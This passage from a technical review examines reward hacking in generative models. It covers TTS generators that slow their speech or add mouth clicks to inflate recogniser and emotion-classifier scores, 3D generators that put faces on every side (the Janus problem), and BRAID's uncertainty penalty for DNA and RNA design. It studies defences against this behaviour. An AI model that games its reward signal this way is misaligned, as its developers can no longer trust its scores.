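*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a reward with the same two components improved naturalness, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

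Recognisers also make fewer mistakes on slow speech, so generators tend to slow down. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) proposes an extra reward that falls as a recording's length moves away from the median of its group. This discourages outliers, but the median comes from the generator's current recordings, so the extra reward stays the same if all the recordings slow down together.

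### Mouth clicks and mixed rewards

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an emotional speech generator that learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants because an emotion classifier scored them highly. The classifier had learned from recordings labelled by emotion, not from preferences. The generator was trained by backpropagation through the classifier, the method ReFL and DRaFT use for images.

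To fix this, they made the classifier less sensitive by softening its training labels, blending pieces of different recordings, and training it to withstand small changes to its internal features. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional speech | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
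| Original classifier as reward | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Less sensitive classifier as reward | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The original classifier raised the emotion rating without improving naturalness, while the less sensitive one improved both. This agrees with Kim and Sim's image results, where smoothing a single reward model also raised held-out scores. The hacking was milder than the description suggests, since the naturalness ratings in the first and third rows are too close to tell apart. *HPRO* (2026) warns of a more serious failure, in which generators raise emotion scores by making speech less intelligible.

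Adding rewards for different goals has had some success in speech. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) combined a KL penalty with three rewards: transcription accuracy, voice similarity and DNSMOS, which predicts listener ratings. They divided each reward by its standard deviation in the batch so that the most variable one wouldn't dominate. On Mandarin texts with the CosyVoice 3.0 generator, voice similarity rose from 0.830 to 0.859 when measured by the model used as a reward, and from 0.777 to 0.804 when measured by a model that wasn't. The character error rate rose slightly, from 1.20% to 1.26%. Ten native speakers per language generally preferred the trained voices.

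The goals still conflicted, as a larger weight on DNSMOS made that score rise faster but slowed the gains in voice similarity. Wang and colleagues write that single rewards often led to hacking. But they don't report held-out scores for single-reward runs or test training without the KL penalty, so the improvement, though real, can't be credited to either defence.

### Scoring 3D objects from flat pictures

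Good 3D training data are scarce, and so are reward models for 3D objects. *Nabla-R2D3* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) renders each object from several camera angles, scores the pictures with an image reward and averages the scores. Two of its rewards, Aesthetic Score and HPSv2, were trained on human judgements. Others check geometry automatically, for example by comparing the object's surface directions with those that a network estimates from the picture.

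Averaging over camera angles uses the same reward model to score every view, so it isn't an ensemble, and the model can make the same mistake each time. A generator can also exploit the average. If a face scores higher than the back of a head, an object with a face on every side gets the highest average. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. It can't be detected by scoring a single view, and an object from a DRaFT-trained generator showed it clearly.

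Nabla-R2D3 preserves the original generator's knowledge by training directly toward the reweighting formula. At each denoising step, it minimises

$$\left\|\nabla \log \frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)} - \frac{\gamma_t}{\beta}\,\nabla r\right\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy object, $r$ is the average over camera angles of the logarithm of the reward, and $\gamma_t$ adjusts for the denoising step. In words, the generator may depart from the reference model only in the direction of higher reward and by a set amount. But the experiments set $1/\beta$ between one million and ten million, so the exact formula would give the reference model almost no influence. A second term limits the change since the previous update, which doesn't limit the total distance.

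The table shows the results for the two rewards based on human judgement. FID measures how far the rendered pictures have drifted, and text match is a CLIP score.

| Training | Aesthetic Score | FID | Text match | HPSv2 | FID | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.72 | 55 | 34.6 | 22.9 | 55 | 34.6 |
| ReFL | 5.82 | 353 | 21.9 | 24.9 | 274 | 32.4 |
| DRaFT | 5.51 | 338 | 22.9 | 32.7 | 225 | 34.0 |
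| Nabla-R2D3 | 6.44 | 218 | 25.9 | 27.9 | 131 | 35.4 |

On Aesthetic Score, Nabla-R2D3 earned more reward than competing methods with less drift, so it did more than slow the optimisation down. The comparison is less clear on HPSv2, where DRaFT earned far more reward. Nabla-R2D3 also drifted far on Aesthetic Score, where FID quadrupled and the text match fell by a quarter. In a separate test, stopping after 200 steps rather than 600 reduced the reward from 6.24 to 5.29 but also reduced FID from 205 to 114.

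ReFL and DRaFT ran without a reference penalty, so it is unknown whether Nabla-R2D3 beats an ordinary KL penalty. The 3D findings also come from a single study.

### Designing DNA and RNA from past measurements

Biologists designing DNA sequences usually can't measure every candidate, so they fit a reward model to past experiments. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways this can go wrong. The generator may produce sequences that could never work, or plausible sequences unlike any that were measured, for which the reward model is unreliable.

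Their method, BRAID, has a penalty for each problem. With $\hat r$ as the fitted reward and $\Gamma(x)$ as its uncertainty about sequence $x$, the ideal generator is

$$\hat\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{(\hat r(x) - \Gamma(x))/\beta}.$$

The KL penalty keeps the generator near the pretrained diffusion model, which has learned what natural sequences look like, while the uncertainty penalty keeps it near the sequences measured in experiments. Neither penalty can replace the other, because a sequence may look natural and still be unlike any that was measured.

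BRAID estimates uncertainty with either a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, or an ensemble of reward models trained on random resamples of the data. With the ensemble, it uses the lowest score, a form of the lower-bound aggregation discussed earlier. The sequence experiments used three models and the image experiments used four. If three models each overestimated half of all sequences, all three would overestimate one in eight even if their errors were independent.

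Chemists call the region where a property predictor works its applicability domain. A strict way to stay within it is to reject every design whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, whereas BRAID lets a high predicted reward make up for some uncertainty. Under BRAID, a design with a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.6, and one with 0.7 and 0.05 scores 0.65, so BRAID ranks the second higher. Under a strict uncertainty limit of 0.35, both designs would pass and the first would rank higher because its predicted reward is higher.

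### What BRAID guarantees

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. If $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the reward model's error for every valid sequence, then for any rival generator $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\Gamma(x)^2]}, \qquad C_\pi = \max_x \frac{\pi(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}.$$

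The loss is at most twice the uncertainty, as in the earlier proof for a single best output, but here the uncertainty is averaged over the rival's sequences. The factor $C_\pi$ converts this into an average over the measured data.

The coverage condition requires $C_\pi$ to be small. Suppose a rival produces only one kind of sequence, which makes up one in 10,000 of those measured, and produces sequences of that kind in the same proportions as the data. Then $C_\pi$ is 10,000 and the bound is 200 times the typical uncertainty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if that uncertainty is below 0.005. If the rival produces anything absent from the data, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

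Unlike this version, a second one can show that BRAID beats every design in the data, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the model uses. The data then need to cover only the features, not every combination of them. For example, if each position in a sequence contributed separately to its activity, measurements of many mediocre sequences could reveal an excellent one that nobody had tested. The bound grows with $\sqrt{d^3/n}$, where $d$ is the effective number of features and $n$ the number of measurements. With 100 features and 700,000 measurements, this term is about 1.2, more than the whole range of the reward.

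### How BRAID performed

The DNA data contained about 700,000 enhancers, sequences that raise gene activity, with their measured activity in cells. The RNA data contained about 300,000 sequences with a measure of how many ribosomes were translating them. For each dataset, Uehara and colleagues trained one network on part of the data to stand in for the true reward. They trained the proxy on the rest, after removing the top 5% of sequences for DNA and the top 40% for RNA.

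Both versions of BRAID produced better sequences than training with the same KL penalty but no uncertainty penalty. The researchers used the stand-in reward to choose when to stop every run, so the advantage doesn't come only from stopping at a better time. This is evidence that a conservative reward can help even when a reference penalty is already in place, as Coste and colleagues found for text. Every run included the KL penalty, so the results don't show what it contributed.

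The same pattern appeared with images of animals. The proxy was a small network that imitated an aesthetic predictor based on human ratings. The true reward was that predictor's score, or zero if a vision-language model couldn't find the requested animal in the picture. The table shows a run with a KL penalty but no uncertainty penalty.

| Checkpoint | Average true reward | Images without the requested animal |
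|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

At checkpoint 3, the images that still showed the animal scored 7.4 on average, so the generator's pictures were getting prettier while some stopped matching the prompt. The KL penalty didn't prevent this at the strength used. BRAID achieved a higher true reward than the best checkpoint of such a run.

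The design of all these tests favoured an uncertainty penalty. In the image test, the same aesthetic predictor labelled the training data and scored the results. In the sequence tests, the proxy and the stand-in reward were trained on measurements from the same laboratory method, so if the method overrates some kind of sequence, both networks will too. Uehara and colleagues didn't make and measure any of the new sequences in a laboratory.
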